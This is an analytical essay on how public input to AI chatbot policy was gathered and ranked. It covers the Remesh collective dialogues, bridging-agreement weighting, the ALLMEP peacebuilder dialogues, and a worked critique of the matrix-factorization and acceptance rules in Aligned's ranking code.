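The number β controls how much a segment's size affects its weight. If β is 1, a segment four times as large as another has four times the weight. If β is ½, it has twice the weight, and if β is 0, size makes no difference.

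α controls how much extra weight goes to segments that disagree. For the segment with the lowest agreement, *b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢⱼ is zero, so the exponential part of the weight is 1. For any other segment the difference is negative, so its weight shrinks as α grows. At α = 0, no segment's weight shrinks. At α = 10, a segment 10 points above the lowest has 37% of the weight it would otherwise have, and at α = 50 it has less than 1%.

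In the invented example, group A has 70 people and group B has 30. Everyone in A and no one in B approved the rule to decline vaccine questions. In A, 45 of the 70 people (64.3%) approved the rule to answer from published evidence, as did 21 of the 30 in B (70%).

| α | β | Resulting measure | Decline | Answer from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Overall approval | 70% | 66% |
| 0 | ½ | Average weighted by the square root of group size | 60% | 67% |
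| 1 | 0 | Soft max-min | 27% | 67% |
| Approaches infinity | 0 | Max-min bridging agreement | 0% | 64% |

The order already reverses in the second row, where the setting gives no extra weight to disagreement and only reduces the larger group's advantage. The team calls this setting "quadratically apportioned agreement" and also suggests combining the square root with a moderate α.

When α approaches infinity, β no longer matters, because the segment with the lowest approval has all the weight, however small it is. At lower values of α, the number of segments organisers create for each trait can also affect the score. With β = 0, for example, five age bands and two genders give age five entries in the average and gender two. This effect disappears with α = 0 and β = 1. Each person then counts once for every trait, and the result is again overall approval, provided that each trait places everyone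 in exactly one segment.

A moderate α would also make the ranking less sensitive to a single bad estimate. Suppose 19 segments have 70% agreement and a prediction error puts the twentieth at 50%. Max-min gives the response a score of 50%, while α = 10 and β = 0 give it 64%. But the response would also score 64% if the 50% were correct and the segment really did object. Raising β has a similar drawback. It reduces the influence of small segments, which have the noisiest estimates, but it also reduces the influence of any minority in those segments.

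Konya, Schirch and colleagues leave the choice of settings open and say it may depend on the situation. When an organisation has to decide an issue on which there is no consensus, they suggest ranking by a simple count of approval rather than by bridging. They also mention using bridging only during the deliberation, to show participants where they agree, and then counting approval to choose the clauses.

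## What the three Remesh policy runs found

The Collective Dialogues team ran its process three times in 2023, targeting the US public. Each run took about two weeks and recruited 1,500 or 1,600 people, 1,000 of them for the final vote. Participants in each run wrote around 5,000 responses and cast nearly 100,000 votes.

Recruiting participants cost $12,000 for the medical advice policy and about $9,500 for each of the other two, not counting the team's own time. At the team's hourly rates, these sums pay for roughly half an hour per participant. As Konya, Schirch and colleagues point out, a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, though its members also get far longer to deliberate.

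### How much support the policies had

In the final dialogue, participants voted on each clause and then said whether they supported the policy as a whole.

| Policy | Overall | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Lowest segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% | 70% (women; Black participants; the non-religious; people with a high school education or less) |
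| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% (religious but not Christian) |
| Vaccines | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% (Republicans) |

The team chose vaccines to stress-test the process with a subject that divides the parties. Democrats were 15 points more favorable than Republicans, but a large majority, 72%, still supported the policy. The medical policy divided people by gender and education, with support from 80% of men and 70% of women, and from 81% of people with a college degree and 70% of those with a high school education or less.

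These gaps are too large to be chance. With around 500 men and 500 women, the standard error of the difference is just under 3 points, so a gap of 10 is more than three standard errors. Estimates for the smaller segments are less certain. The team drew its categories so that each of the 19 segments had at least 100 people, and a support rate of 75% among 100 people has a standard error of about 4 points. Chance tends to push the lowest of 19 rates down, so sampling error alone makes the published minimums more likely to be too low than too high.

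The 100-person rule merges small groups into larger ones, which can hide differences between them. Hispanic participants made up 7% of the sample, about 70 people, and the team counted them under "other" race along with Asian and mixed-race participants. This segment's support for the medical policy was 76%. Support could have been about the same throughout the segment, or it could have been 60% among the 70 Hispanic participants and 85% among the other 120. The views of Jewish and Muslim participants, each about 1% of the sample, could be hidden in a similar way.

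### Which clauses passed

Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. Here are some from both ends of the range, shortened:

| Policy | Clause | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Always suggest consulting a medical professional | 94% |
| Wars and conflicts | Don't collect or reveal information that could put a person involved in a conflict at greater risk | 94% |
| Wars and conflicts | Don't generate anything that imitates credible news or statements by world leaders | 91% |
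| Medical advice | Once the user has been directed to emergency services, give approved instructions for urgent treatment such as CPR | 65% |
| Vaccines | Where doctors have not reached consensus, offer a range of evidence without claiming a definitive answer | 64% |
| Medical advice | Offer research-based information, but no diagnosis or treatment advice | 63% |

The clauses with the most support call for caution, privacy and honesty, which few people oppose in any setting, while those with the least support decide contested questions. The 64% clause, the least popular in its policy, covers what an AI should say when experts disagree, which is the question that made vaccines a hard test. Some fairly specific instructions did better, including this one from the vaccine policy, which 77% supported: "In cases of contradiction between pharmaceutical company information and medical journals,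 prioritize medical journals."

The experts' hierarchy of medical evidence had 64% support in the medical policy and 73% in the vaccine policy, where the clause also included an instruction for the AI to refer to trusted, accredited sources. All three policies had a clause on regular updates as AI and people's understanding of it develop, with support of 74%, 92% and 88%, or 85% on average.

OpenAI reported that "all policy guidelines" from this process had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. That is true of the three whole policies, give or take rounding, but it can't be true of every clause. The three party groups made up about 99% of each sample, so a clause with 72% support in each group would have at least 71% overall, and several clauses had less. A voter who disliked one clause out of a dozen could still reasonably support the whole policy. Konya, Schirch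 and colleagues report the lowest segment's support only for whole policies.

The team also had GPT-4 compare every policy clause with every clause of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found no conflicts. This is a weak test, because GPT-4 classed 73% to 87% of the pairs as unrelated and nobody reports checking its judgements against a lawyer's.

### What participants thought of the process

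The team asked some questions twice in the same session to see whether taking part changed people's minds. In the first two dialogues of each run, it asked whether the public has insights useful for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions, and the share who said yes rose every time. In the final dialogue of each run, support for the policy also rose after people voted on the clauses one by one.

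Konya, Schirch and colleagues call this "basic evidence" that deliberation changed participants' views. That seems about right, since there was no control group and people who have just approved most of a policy's clauses may feel obliged to approve the whole policy. The discussion guide puts the vote on the whole policy after the votes on its clauses, so the headline figures of 75%, 81% and 78% are probably the later, higher ones.

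Most participants also trusted the process to produce a policy that reflects informed public consensus. The share rose from 69% in the first dialogues to 76% in the second and 82% in the last. These were separate dialogues, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's trust grew. People in the first had to trust that someone would turn their responses into a good policy, while people in the last could see the finished policy. Across all the dialogues, 87% found the experience enjoyable or meaningful. About a tenth of the recruits dropped out before reaching these questions at the end, and they may have enjoyed it less.

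### The people who worry about AI

Participants were a good deal more optimistic about AI than the US public. For the medical policy, the team compared its final sample with a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation:

| View of AI | Support policy | Oppose | Unsure | Share of sample | Share of US public (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 54% | 27% | 19% | 26% | 52% |
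| Concerned and excited in equal measure | 78% | 9% | 13% | 43% | 36% |
| Mainly excited | 87% | 5% | 8% | 31% | 10% |

Konya, Schirch and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as 10 points lower than they measured. The calculation is easy to repeat. Weighting the three support rates by Pew's shares, which add up to 98%, gives

(0.10 × 87 + 0.36 × 78 + 0.52 × 54) / 0.98 ≈ 66%

That is about 9 points below the measured 75%. If the 2% missing from Pew's figures do not support the policy, the result is 65%, the full 10 points lower. The estimate assumes that Pew's figures are accurate and still applied. It corrects for nothing else, although the sample also had too many people with only a high school education, who liked the medical policy less. Adjusting for education alone would raise support by 1 or 2 points, which makes up only a little of the difference.

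A policy supported by two thirds of the public is still popular, but the damage to the bridging result is more serious. People more concerned than excited about AI made up about a quarter of the sample, easily enough to form a segment. If the team had treated them as one, the medical policy's lowest support in any segment would have been 54% instead of 70%. A person's view of AI is an opinion rather than a demographic trait, but so, more or less, is party allegiance. It is hard to think of a division that matters more for a policy about AI, and by Pew's figures the more concerned group is about half the country.

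OpenAI also mentions a small group in every session who opposed any restriction on what an assistant may answer.

### How much credit belongs to bridging

Even if the support figures are accurate, they don't show that ranking by the lowest segment works better than ranking by overall approval, because no run had a second policy to compare with the first. GPT-4, the facilitators, experts and a second group of participants also shaped the text after the ranking, and any of them could have made the policies more popular. A competent policy writer might also have got 80% support without any ranking, by writing that the AI should cite its sources and tell people to see a doctor.

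A fair test would build two policies from the responses of a single dialogue, one from the responses with the highest max-min bridging agreement and one from those with the highest overall approval. The rest of the process would be the same for both, and each final voter would see one policy, chosen at random. With 1,000 voters for each policy, a difference in overall support of about 4 points would be distinguishable from chance. In a segment of 100 people, the difference would have to be about 12 points, and bridging is supposed to help most in the smallest segments. The experiment would therefore need either more voters than the 2023 runs had or oversampling of small groups.

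### Asking about aims instead of rules

The team's next project on chatbots got much higher support by asking a different question. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues argue that when people vote on a rule for a chatbot, they combine what they want to happen with a guess about what the rule will do. Two people may both want a user in crisis to survive, but one expects blunt advice to help and the other expects it to backfire. They will disagree about the rule, and the vote won't show that they share an aim.

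The researchers therefore asked the public only about aims, which they call objectives, and left the rules to seven mental health experts. The objectives describe either outcomes, such as the user avoiding impulsive actions, or values, such as compassion. About 600 people took part in two dialogues covering three types of question, from general information about mental health to emergencies. Overall support for the three sets of objectives was 96% to 98%. Support in the least supportive segment ranged from 92% to 96% across the three sets, and this time the segments included groups based on how excited people were about AI.

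That addition solves the problem with the 2023 figures. The sample was again too optimistic about AI. Only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited, compared with Pew's 52%. But if each of these groups supports a set of objectives at 92% or more, reweighting the groups cannot bring total support below 92%.

The researchers compare their result with 76% support for a policy on mental health from the earlier process. That figure is for the 2023 medical policy's single clause on mental health, which told the AI to respond kindly and suggest a counselor or helpline. The whole policy had 75%. The researchers suspect that separating aims from predictions explains the rise, and add that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies". This is surely true, but partly because the objectives leave out what people argue about. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to leave its users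 with harmful stereotypes about mental illness. The 2024 process also dropped objectives that missed its thresholds, while the 2023 process did not drop clauses this way.

The experts made the harder choices. They wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each type of question, and the public never voted on these rules. Under one rule, the chatbot must never promise that a recommendation will improve a symptom. For each rule and objective, the experts said whether the rule would help, hurt or make no difference, and the researchers subtracted the share who said "hurt" from the share who said "help". Averaged over the objectives, the rules scored between 0.13 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. So the experts expected every rule to do some good on balance, but they agreed far less about the rules than the public did about the objectives.

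A language model then graded chatbot answers by how well they followed the rules, and its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with the experts' own assessments of 65 answers. Experts' personal support for a rule had a slightly negative correlation, −0.17 on average, with how useful the rule was for judging answers, while their ratings of whether it would achieve the objectives had a correlation of 0.23. With seven experts and 65 answers, these last two correlations are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit the argument that approving of a rule is different from knowing whether it works.

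### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Between April and July 2024, the researchers used a version of the process with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society organisations. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues report that around 138 peacebuilders took part, about six months into the war that followed the attacks of 7 October 2023. The US runs had used age, religion and party as proxies for whatever disagreements might exist, whereas here the relevant divide was known from the start to be between the sides of the conflict.

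The organisers settled on three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either of the others. Each group first held its own dialogue, partly to build enough trust for a joint one. Participants named "red lines", things they would not do themselves or would not accept from the other side. Each of the top red lines that Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza set for each other was related to one the other side had set for itself. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians.

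Knowing the sides changed the bridging step in two ways. One was the additional list of responses that the researchers drew up with the model behind Community Notes. The model gives each statement a number *i* for its appeal and a number *f* for its slant, with zero meaning no slant. The list included statements that came close enough to the point *f* = 0, *i* = 2, measured by

distance = √(*f*² + (*i* − 2)²)

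In an invented example, one statement has an appeal of 1.4 and a slant of 0.8, for a distance of 1.0. A second has a lower appeal, 1.2, but a slant of only 0.3, and it ranks higher because its distance is smaller, at 0.85. The model infers the main disagreement from the votes, so among people who all work for peace, that disagreement may not be between Israelis and Palestinians.

The other change, in the final vote, addressed this. Everyone voted on every statement, and the researchers scored each statement only by its lowest agreement among the three national groups. This gave each group equal power over the result even if turnout was uneven, as the organisers expected. Scoring by overall approval would have given the largest group the most influence.

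About 120 people joined the last phase and produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to residents of the region, each with at least 84%. The smallest of the three groups had at most about 40 members, so one person could move its rate by about 2.5 points or more. The researchers chose not to publish separate figures for each side because someone might use them to stir up further division, so readers can't tell which group the 84% belongs to.

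Participants also ranked the statements. A statement received one point for each first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers averaged these points within each group and then across the three groups. The demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages scored 0.88. Since any rank below first earns at most half a point, at least 76% of people, averaged over the groups, must have put it first.

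Higher agreement did not always mean higher importance among the five messages to residents. The call to end the occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest agreement, 84%, but came second when the researchers ranked the messages by repeatedly eliminating the one with the fewest first-place rankings. A call for a regional coalition against violence and extremism had 92% agreement but came last. If the organisers had used max-min agreement to choose one message to cut, they would have cut the one about the occupation.

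Konya, Thorburn and colleagues note that people on different sides agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so a ranking based on agreement alone may favor the bland ones. They would like to combine agreement with some measure of how concrete a statement is. According to ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024), Jewish Israelis emphasized relationships and trauma, while Palestinians emphasized justice, self-determination and an end to the occupation. The joint demands to world leaders include recognition of both sides' trauma but don't mention the occupation, which appears only in the messages to residents.

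All of the participants had already chosen to work for peace, and the researchers warn against reading the results as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. A Paris Peace Forum project page (2025) lists 420 peacebuilders, presumably including later rounds, and reports that a 2025 dialogue with the Israeli public found openness to regional normalization that includes recognition of a Palestinian state. A parallel process with the Palestinian public was due to begin that June, using an online panel that ALLMEP was building with Remesh.

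## How Aligned separates shared approval from one-sided approval

The Collective Dialogues team had to choose its segments before it could look for agreement across them. Aligned's ranking is based only on who usually disagrees with whom in the votes, not on demographic traits.

Users of Aligned propose guidelines for an AI model and rate other people's proposals. Between these steps, an AI refines each proposal and avoids partisan language, according to *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an attendee's notes from OpenAI's September 2023 showcase for the grant teams. In *Aligned*, Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) call the list of accepted guidelines a constitution. Their first tests, with 680 participants, produced a constitution of 30 guidelines.

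The AI's rewriting may help a good but badly worded proposal, but it may also remove whatever made the proposal worth arguing about. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk for AI-written notes on X, which could converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style because it does well in a bridging-based ranking. Three of the paper's authors work on Community Notes.

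### A vote as a sum of four parts

Aligned's ranking model comes from Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors rate one another's notes as helpful or not. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team, Jay Baxter explains that the algorithm looks for notes that people agree on even though they disagreed in their past ratings.

Like Remesh's model, the technique, *matrix factorization*, gives each voter a few learned numbers, but it uses only the votes and not the text. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula. With guidelines in place of notes, it is

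predicted vote of person *i* on guideline *j* = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *f*ᵢ × *g*ⱼ

A vote is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. The global constant μ reflects how readily people approve of guidelines in general, and the voter intercept *a*ᵢ reflects how much more or less readily this voter approves. The *polarity factors* *f*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ place the voter and the guideline on the main line of disagreement. Their product raises the predicted vote if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The *guideline intercept* *b*ⱼ is the approval that the other terms don't account for, and the ranking uses it as the guideline's score.

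The earlier example of two rules for vaccine questions, with 70 voters in group A and 30 in group B, shows how this works. Suppose that μ and the voter intercept add up to 0.5 for everybody, and that the model gives members of A a factor of +1 and members of B a factor of −1. These numbers then reproduce both groups' approval rates:

| Candidate rule | Approval in A | Approval in B | Overall approval | Guideline intercept | Guideline factor |
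|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and refer to a doctor | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Answer from published evidence | 64% | 70% | 66% | 0.17 | −0.03 |

For the first rule, the predicted approval is 0.5 + 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 in group A and 0.5 + 0 − 1 × 0.5 = 0 in group B. The factor accounts for all of the difference between the groups, leaving the rule's intercept at 0. The second rule's approval hardly depends on the group, so its intercept is higher and it ranks above the first rule despite its lower overall approval.

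This result depends on where zero lies on the scale, because the intercept describes how a voter with a factor of zero would react. In the table, zero is halfway between the groups. If the model gives A a factor of 0 and B a factor of −1, it can reproduce the same approval rates with intercepts of 0.50 for the first rule and 0.14 for the second. The order then reverses, and the ranking follows group A alone. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) similarly points out that individual raters with estimated factors near zero look like neutral evaluators, and that their votes affect a note's score most.

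Both placements of zero fit the votes equally well, so the model's penalties on large numbers determine which one it uses. A small change to a penalty can therefore matter a great deal.

### The evidence from Birdwatch

Birdwatch at first selected notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful. Wojcik and colleagues compared this supermajority rule with matrix factorization in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and those who saw a note chosen by supermajority were 22% less likely. Democrats found the matrix factorization notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

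The team used this survey to choose its algorithm from several candidates, so some of the chosen algorithm's advantage may be luck. In a second survey, of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. Notes in that survey also had to meet a lower bar than the one Twitter used to decide what to show the public, which could explain part of why the reduction was smaller.

Another reason for caution in applying these results to Aligned is that, according to Baxter, people who disagree substantially tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. Both sides can check a note that says a video is two years old, but they have no comparable way to check a guideline on how an AI should discuss abortion. Agreement on the guideline therefore shows little more than that both sides accept it.

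### Aligned's version of the model

Energize AI (2023) published its ranking program as a notebook, a document that combines code with the output of a past run. The program first converts ratings stored as "helpful" to 1 and all other ratings to 0, leaving blanks for guidelines that a person did not rate. A lukewarm or undecided rating would therefore count as a rejection. Community Notes now counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

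The program then looks for the numbers that make the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model is doing, as small as possible. Written out for a single vote *r*, Aligned's loss is

(*r* − predicted vote)² + 0.15 × (μ² + *a*ᵢ² + *b*ⱼ²) + 0.03 × (|*f*ᵢ| + |*g*ⱼ|)

and the program averages this over all votes. The first part punishes wrong predictions. The other two are penalties on large intercepts and large factors. Without them, a model with so many adjustable numbers and so few votes could explain almost anything.

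The model penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, with weights of 0.15 and 0.03. Wojcik and colleagues chose this ratio so that the model would explain ratings by viewpoint as far as possible before attributing them to a note's general appeal. They preferred missing some good notes to publishing bad ones. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which reproduces the algorithm from X's published code, uses the same ratio.

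Aligned copied both weights but changed the second penalty:

| | Birdwatch (2022) | Aligned (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on intercepts | 0.15 × square | 0.15 × square |
| Penalty on factors | 0.03 × square | 0.03 × absolute value |
| Dimensions of disagreement | One | One |
| Votes removed before fitting | Raters with fewer than 10 ratings, notes with fewer than 5 | None |
| Second fit without unreliable raters | Yes | No |

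According to the notebook, its loss function is based on the Community Notes algorithm, but the notebook contains no explanation for the absolute values. The change may have been deliberate, since absolute-value penalties are a standard way to set unimportant numbers to zero. The choice of penalty may matter. The notes on X form a diamond when plotted by intercept and factor, with the most helpful notes near the middle of the political line, and Baxter says a different penalty might have produced a curved diamond or a star.

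Both systems model only one line of disagreement. Adding a second line to Birdwatch's model reduced the prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, and Wojcik and colleagues expected to add more lines as the number of contributors grew. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits two lines to the much larger set of ratings that X has since released. With only one line, Aligned can't represent a group that disagrees with the rest about religion, for example, if most disputes on the platform are about something else. The group's objections then lower a guideline's intercept only in proportion to the group's size, much as they would lower overall approval.

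Birdwatch's second fit dropped raters whose early ratings matched a note's eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. In September 2022, X also made contributors' right to write notes depend on their agreement with the outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the line then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained there moved closer to the centre on average. Some of this could reflect new people joining, but long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that people were adapting to the rule. Aligned's notebook has no comparable rule, so a voter who always disagrees with the majority counts as much as anybody else and has no reason in the ranking to hide that disagreement.

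### A guideline with three votes

The code charges the penalties once per vote. A guideline's penalty therefore grows at the same rate as the evidence about it. If voters of average readiness all approve a guideline, and μ and *a*ᵢ add up to 0.5, its best intercept is

*b* = (1 − 0.5) / 1.15 ≈ 0.43

whether three people have voted or 300.

*Two Fault Lines* instead uses a fixed penalty for each note and rater. With few ratings, the penalty outweighs the evidence and pulls the numbers towards zero, so a note needs more ratings to reach a high intercept. Aligned's model has no such safeguard, and the platform relies on a separate minimum number of ratings when it accepts guidelines.

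The choice is less clear-cut for voters. A fixed penalty keeps the estimated leanings of people with few votes near zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* warns that these people then look neutral and gain influence they may not deserve. Aligned's penalty avoids that, but it lets the model give a leaning inferred from two votes as much weight as one inferred from 50, so a newcomer who happens to approve two one-sided guidelines looks like a partisan.

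### How absolute values can hide a small group's dissent

The following derivation from Aligned's loss function uses invented votes, so it shows what the loss function permits, not what happened on the platform.

Suppose 100 people rate the same ten guidelines. Ninety belong to a majority and ten to a minority, and each group votes as a bloc. Everyone approves seven guidelines and rejects an eighth. Only the majority approves the ninth, and only the minority approves the tenth. Each group approves eight of the ten, so neither is more generous.

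To explain the two disputed guidelines, the model has to put some distance between the groups. Suppose the distance is one unit. The penalty on voters' factors depends on where the model puts the zero:

| Majority's factor | Minority's factor | Sum of absolute values over 100 voters | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | 18 | 9 |
| 0 | −1 | 10 | 10 |

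Giving a nonzero leaning to ten people adds less penalty than giving one to 90. The absolute-value penalty is therefore smallest when the majority is exactly at zero. The squared penalty is smallest when the majority is close to zero, at 0.1, and the minority is at −0.9. Judging from this table alone, the two penalties would seem to behave almost alike.

Squared and absolute-value penalties on the factors give different results because the model also penalizes high intercepts. It can lower the intercepts by giving the majority a positive factor and attributing some of its approval to viewpoint. A squared penalty barely discourages this at first, since the square of 0.01 is only 0.0001, so the majority's factor moves away from zero. An absolute-value penalty rises at the same rate from the start. In this example, moving the majority's factor off zero would reduce the rest of the loss by 0.021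 per unit for each of its votes but add a penalty of 0.03, so the factor stays at zero.

Using absolute values gives two solutions at which no small change reduces the loss. Starting from the first solution and using squares instead leads to the result in the last row.

| Penalty on factors | Majority's factor | Minority's factor | Intercept if all approve | Intercept if only the majority approves |
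|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, first solution | 0 | −1.26 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Absolute values, second solution | 0.71 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Squares | 0.62 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.03 |

So the intercept can stay high. In the first solution, a guideline that all ten members of the minority reject scores 0.41, barely below the 0.43 of a guideline with unanimous approval. A model with no factors would give the contested guideline 0.34. The factors are supposed to discount one-sided approval, but here they discount the minority's objection instead, which lifts the guideline above Aligned's acceptance cut-off of 0.375.

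The minority's approval has just as little effect. The guideline that only the minority wants scores −0.42, and the one that nobody wants scores −0.44. This ranking is close to majority rule, although the model has identified the dissenting group correctly.

The second solution treats the majority's approval of the disputed guideline as one-sided and gives the guideline a negative score, as bridging is meant to do. Its loss is 0.0602, compared with 0.0591 for the first, so minimizing the loss slightly favors the first solution, which hides the dissent. A fixed cut-off of 0.375 also can't be interpreted consistently here, because even the unanimous guidelines score below it in the second solution, and with squares.

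As the minority grows, moving the majority off zero does more to improve the model's fit to the disputed guidelines. In this example, the first solution disappears once the minority exceeds about 16% of voters. This particular problem could therefore affect a group of 10%, but not a group of 30% like group B in the vaccine example.

Real people don't vote in blocks, most of the real vote matrix is empty, and the share of disputed guidelines also affects the result. In this example, the absolute-value penalty creates a trap for small groups that a squared penalty doesn't, but we can't determine from the derivation how often Aligned fell into it.

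### Where the program starts and stops

When a loss function has more than one solution, the starting point can determine which one the program finds. Aligned uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts every number slightly to reduce the loss. It starts from the values stored after earlier runs and gives new voters and guidelines random intercepts and factors between 0 and 1.

All the random factors are therefore positive, so new voters start on the same side of the line whatever they think. This starting point is closer to the second solution, in which the majority has a positive factor and the minority has none, than to the first. It may have protected small groups on Aligned by accident, although the stored values could have produced a different result. The notebook downloads those values and the votes from Energize AI's server, so the published code alone isn't enough to tell whether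 it did.

The program also moves slowly. Because it averages the loss over all votes, each guideline's share of the adjustment shrinks as the total number of votes grows. With the other numbers held fixed, each step closes this fraction of the gap between a guideline's intercept and its best value:

0.1 × 2 × 1.15 × (the guideline's share of all votes)

The code sets the step size to 0.1. For a guideline with 1% of the votes, each step closes 0.23% of the remaining gap between its current value and its best value, so 100 steps close about 21% of the original gap. A new guideline that starts at a random value of 0.9 and has a best value of 0.41 is still at about 0.80 after those 100 steps.

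The program runs for at least 100 steps and at most 10,000. Between those limits, it stops early if the loss barely changes from one step to the next, which can mean that it has found the best values or just that the steps are small. The code sets a tolerance of 0.00000001, but the comparison function it calls also accepts, by default, any relative change below 0.001%, and in practice this looser test determines when the program stops early. The run recorded in Energize AI's notebook, dated 25 September 2023, stopped at the 100-step minimum.

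Repeated runs would fix much of this, because each run starts from the results the previous one sent back to the platform. Ten runs of 100 steps would bring the guideline in the example down from 0.9 to about 0.46. Voters' intercepts would take longer to adjust. If 680 people had cast equal numbers of votes, a run of 100 steps would close only about 3% of the gap for each intercept. The factors, which are meant to record who disagrees with whom, also change slowly, so after a single run a new voter's position on the line is still mostly the random number the program started with.

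## How Aligned decides which guidelines to accept

Once the factorization model has given every guideline an intercept, the same notebook picks the guidelines for the constitution. A guideline gets in if it passes all three of these tests:

- its intercept is above 0.375
- at least five people have rated it
- at least 80% of those people rated it "helpful"

Energize AI gives no reason for these numbers in the code. The first is slightly easier to meet than the cut-off on X, where a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40. Wojcik and colleagues used that value in 2022, and Alimohammadi and colleagues still give it in 2026. Birdwatch also classed notes with an intercept of −0.08 or less as not helpful. Notes in between stayed open for more ratings, a middle category that Aligned's code doesn't have.

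The 80% floor resembles the supermajority rule that Birdwatch replaced with bridging-based ranking, so a guideline on Aligned has to satisfy a version of both rules.

Aligned would reject both invented vaccine rules because their approval rates (70% and 66%) and intercepts (0.00 and 0.17) are too low. The Remesh process could build a clause from the second rule, but Aligned would have no rule on the subject. This may be the most common outcome for guidelines on divisive subjects.

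### What the 80% floor allows

The floor makes it very hard for a minority to get a guideline accepted. Suppose a group that makes up 10% of raters wants a guideline that matters mainly to its own members, and all of them approve it. The guideline still needs approval from 78% of the other raters, compared with 89% if nobody in the group approved it.

A group's ability to block a guideline also depends on its size. If everyone outside the group approves, a group of 20% or less can't bring approval below the 80% floor, even if all its members object. A larger group can, but only if it is fairly united. If two thirds of a 30% group reject a guideline, approval is still exactly 80%, with 70% from outside the group and 10% from within it. Max-min would give that guideline a score of 33%.

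According to the notes in *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day*, an attendee at OpenAI's showcase asked whether Aligned adjusts for minorities or culturally disadvantaged groups, or is "just simple by numbers". The published code goes by numbers, and none of its tests use demographic traits, so any protection for a group of 20% or less has to come from the intercept.

That protection is unreliable. In the earlier example with a majority of 90 voters and a minority of ten, Aligned would accept the seven unanimous guidelines and the one that only the majority approves under the first solution, and nothing under the second. A model without polarity factors would accept only the unanimous guidelines.

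### Five ratings are very few

With five ratings, a guideline meets the floor if four people approve it. The table shows how often a guideline would reach 80% approval by chance if its raters were a random sample of the public:

| True approval | 5 ratings | 20 ratings | 50 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% | 8% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

The second row covers a guideline that a group of 30% rejects outright and everybody else approves. In theory this group is big enough to block it, but after five ratings the guideline meets the floor slightly more than half the time, often because at most one member of the group happened to rate it. For a group of 10%, there is a 59% chance that none of its members are among the five raters.

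The intercept doesn't make up for the low minimum number of ratings, because the model doesn't adjust it for whether a guideline has five ratings or 500. However, the notebook retests every guideline on all the votes so far each time it runs, so a guideline accepted by luck can drop out later if people keep rating it.

### The intercept test depends on the other guidelines

How much approval a guideline needs to reach an intercept of 0.375 depends on how popular the other guidelines are. This isn't in the notebook, but it follows from the loss function if we assume that everyone rates every guideline, there is no polarization (so all the polarity factors are zero), and the program runs until the loss is as small as possible.

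Let *R* be the average approval of all the guidelines in the pool, accepted or not, and *r* the approval of one guideline. Three numbers share the job of explaining *R*: the global constant μ, the average voter intercept and the average guideline intercept. The model penalizes all three equally, so at the minimum they are equal. If each of them is *x*, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

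0.15*x* = *R* − 3*x*, so *x* = *R*/3.15

The left side comes from the penalty and the right side is the part of *R* that the three numbers leave unexplained. For a single guideline with intercept *b*, the same step gives

0.15*b* = *r* − 2*R*/3.15 − *b*, so *b* = (*r* − 2*R*/3.15) / 1.15

The term 2*R*/3.15 is μ plus the average voter intercept. It represents the approval that the model expects before it considers the guideline itself, and it rises with *R*. For an intercept above 0.375, a guideline needs

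*r* > 0.431 + 0.635*R*

| Average approval of the pool | Intercept of a unanimous guideline | Approval needed to pass the intercept test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 62% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 75% |
| 60% | 0.54 | 81% |
| 70% | 0.48 | 88% |
| 80% | 0.43 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.37 | None passes |

When the pool's average approval is below about 58%, the 80% floor is the stricter test and the intercept test rejects nothing more. Above 58%, the intercept test is stricter, but without polarization it is just a higher approval threshold. Above about 89.6%, even a guideline that everyone approves fails, so the constitution would be empty if everyone approved every guideline.

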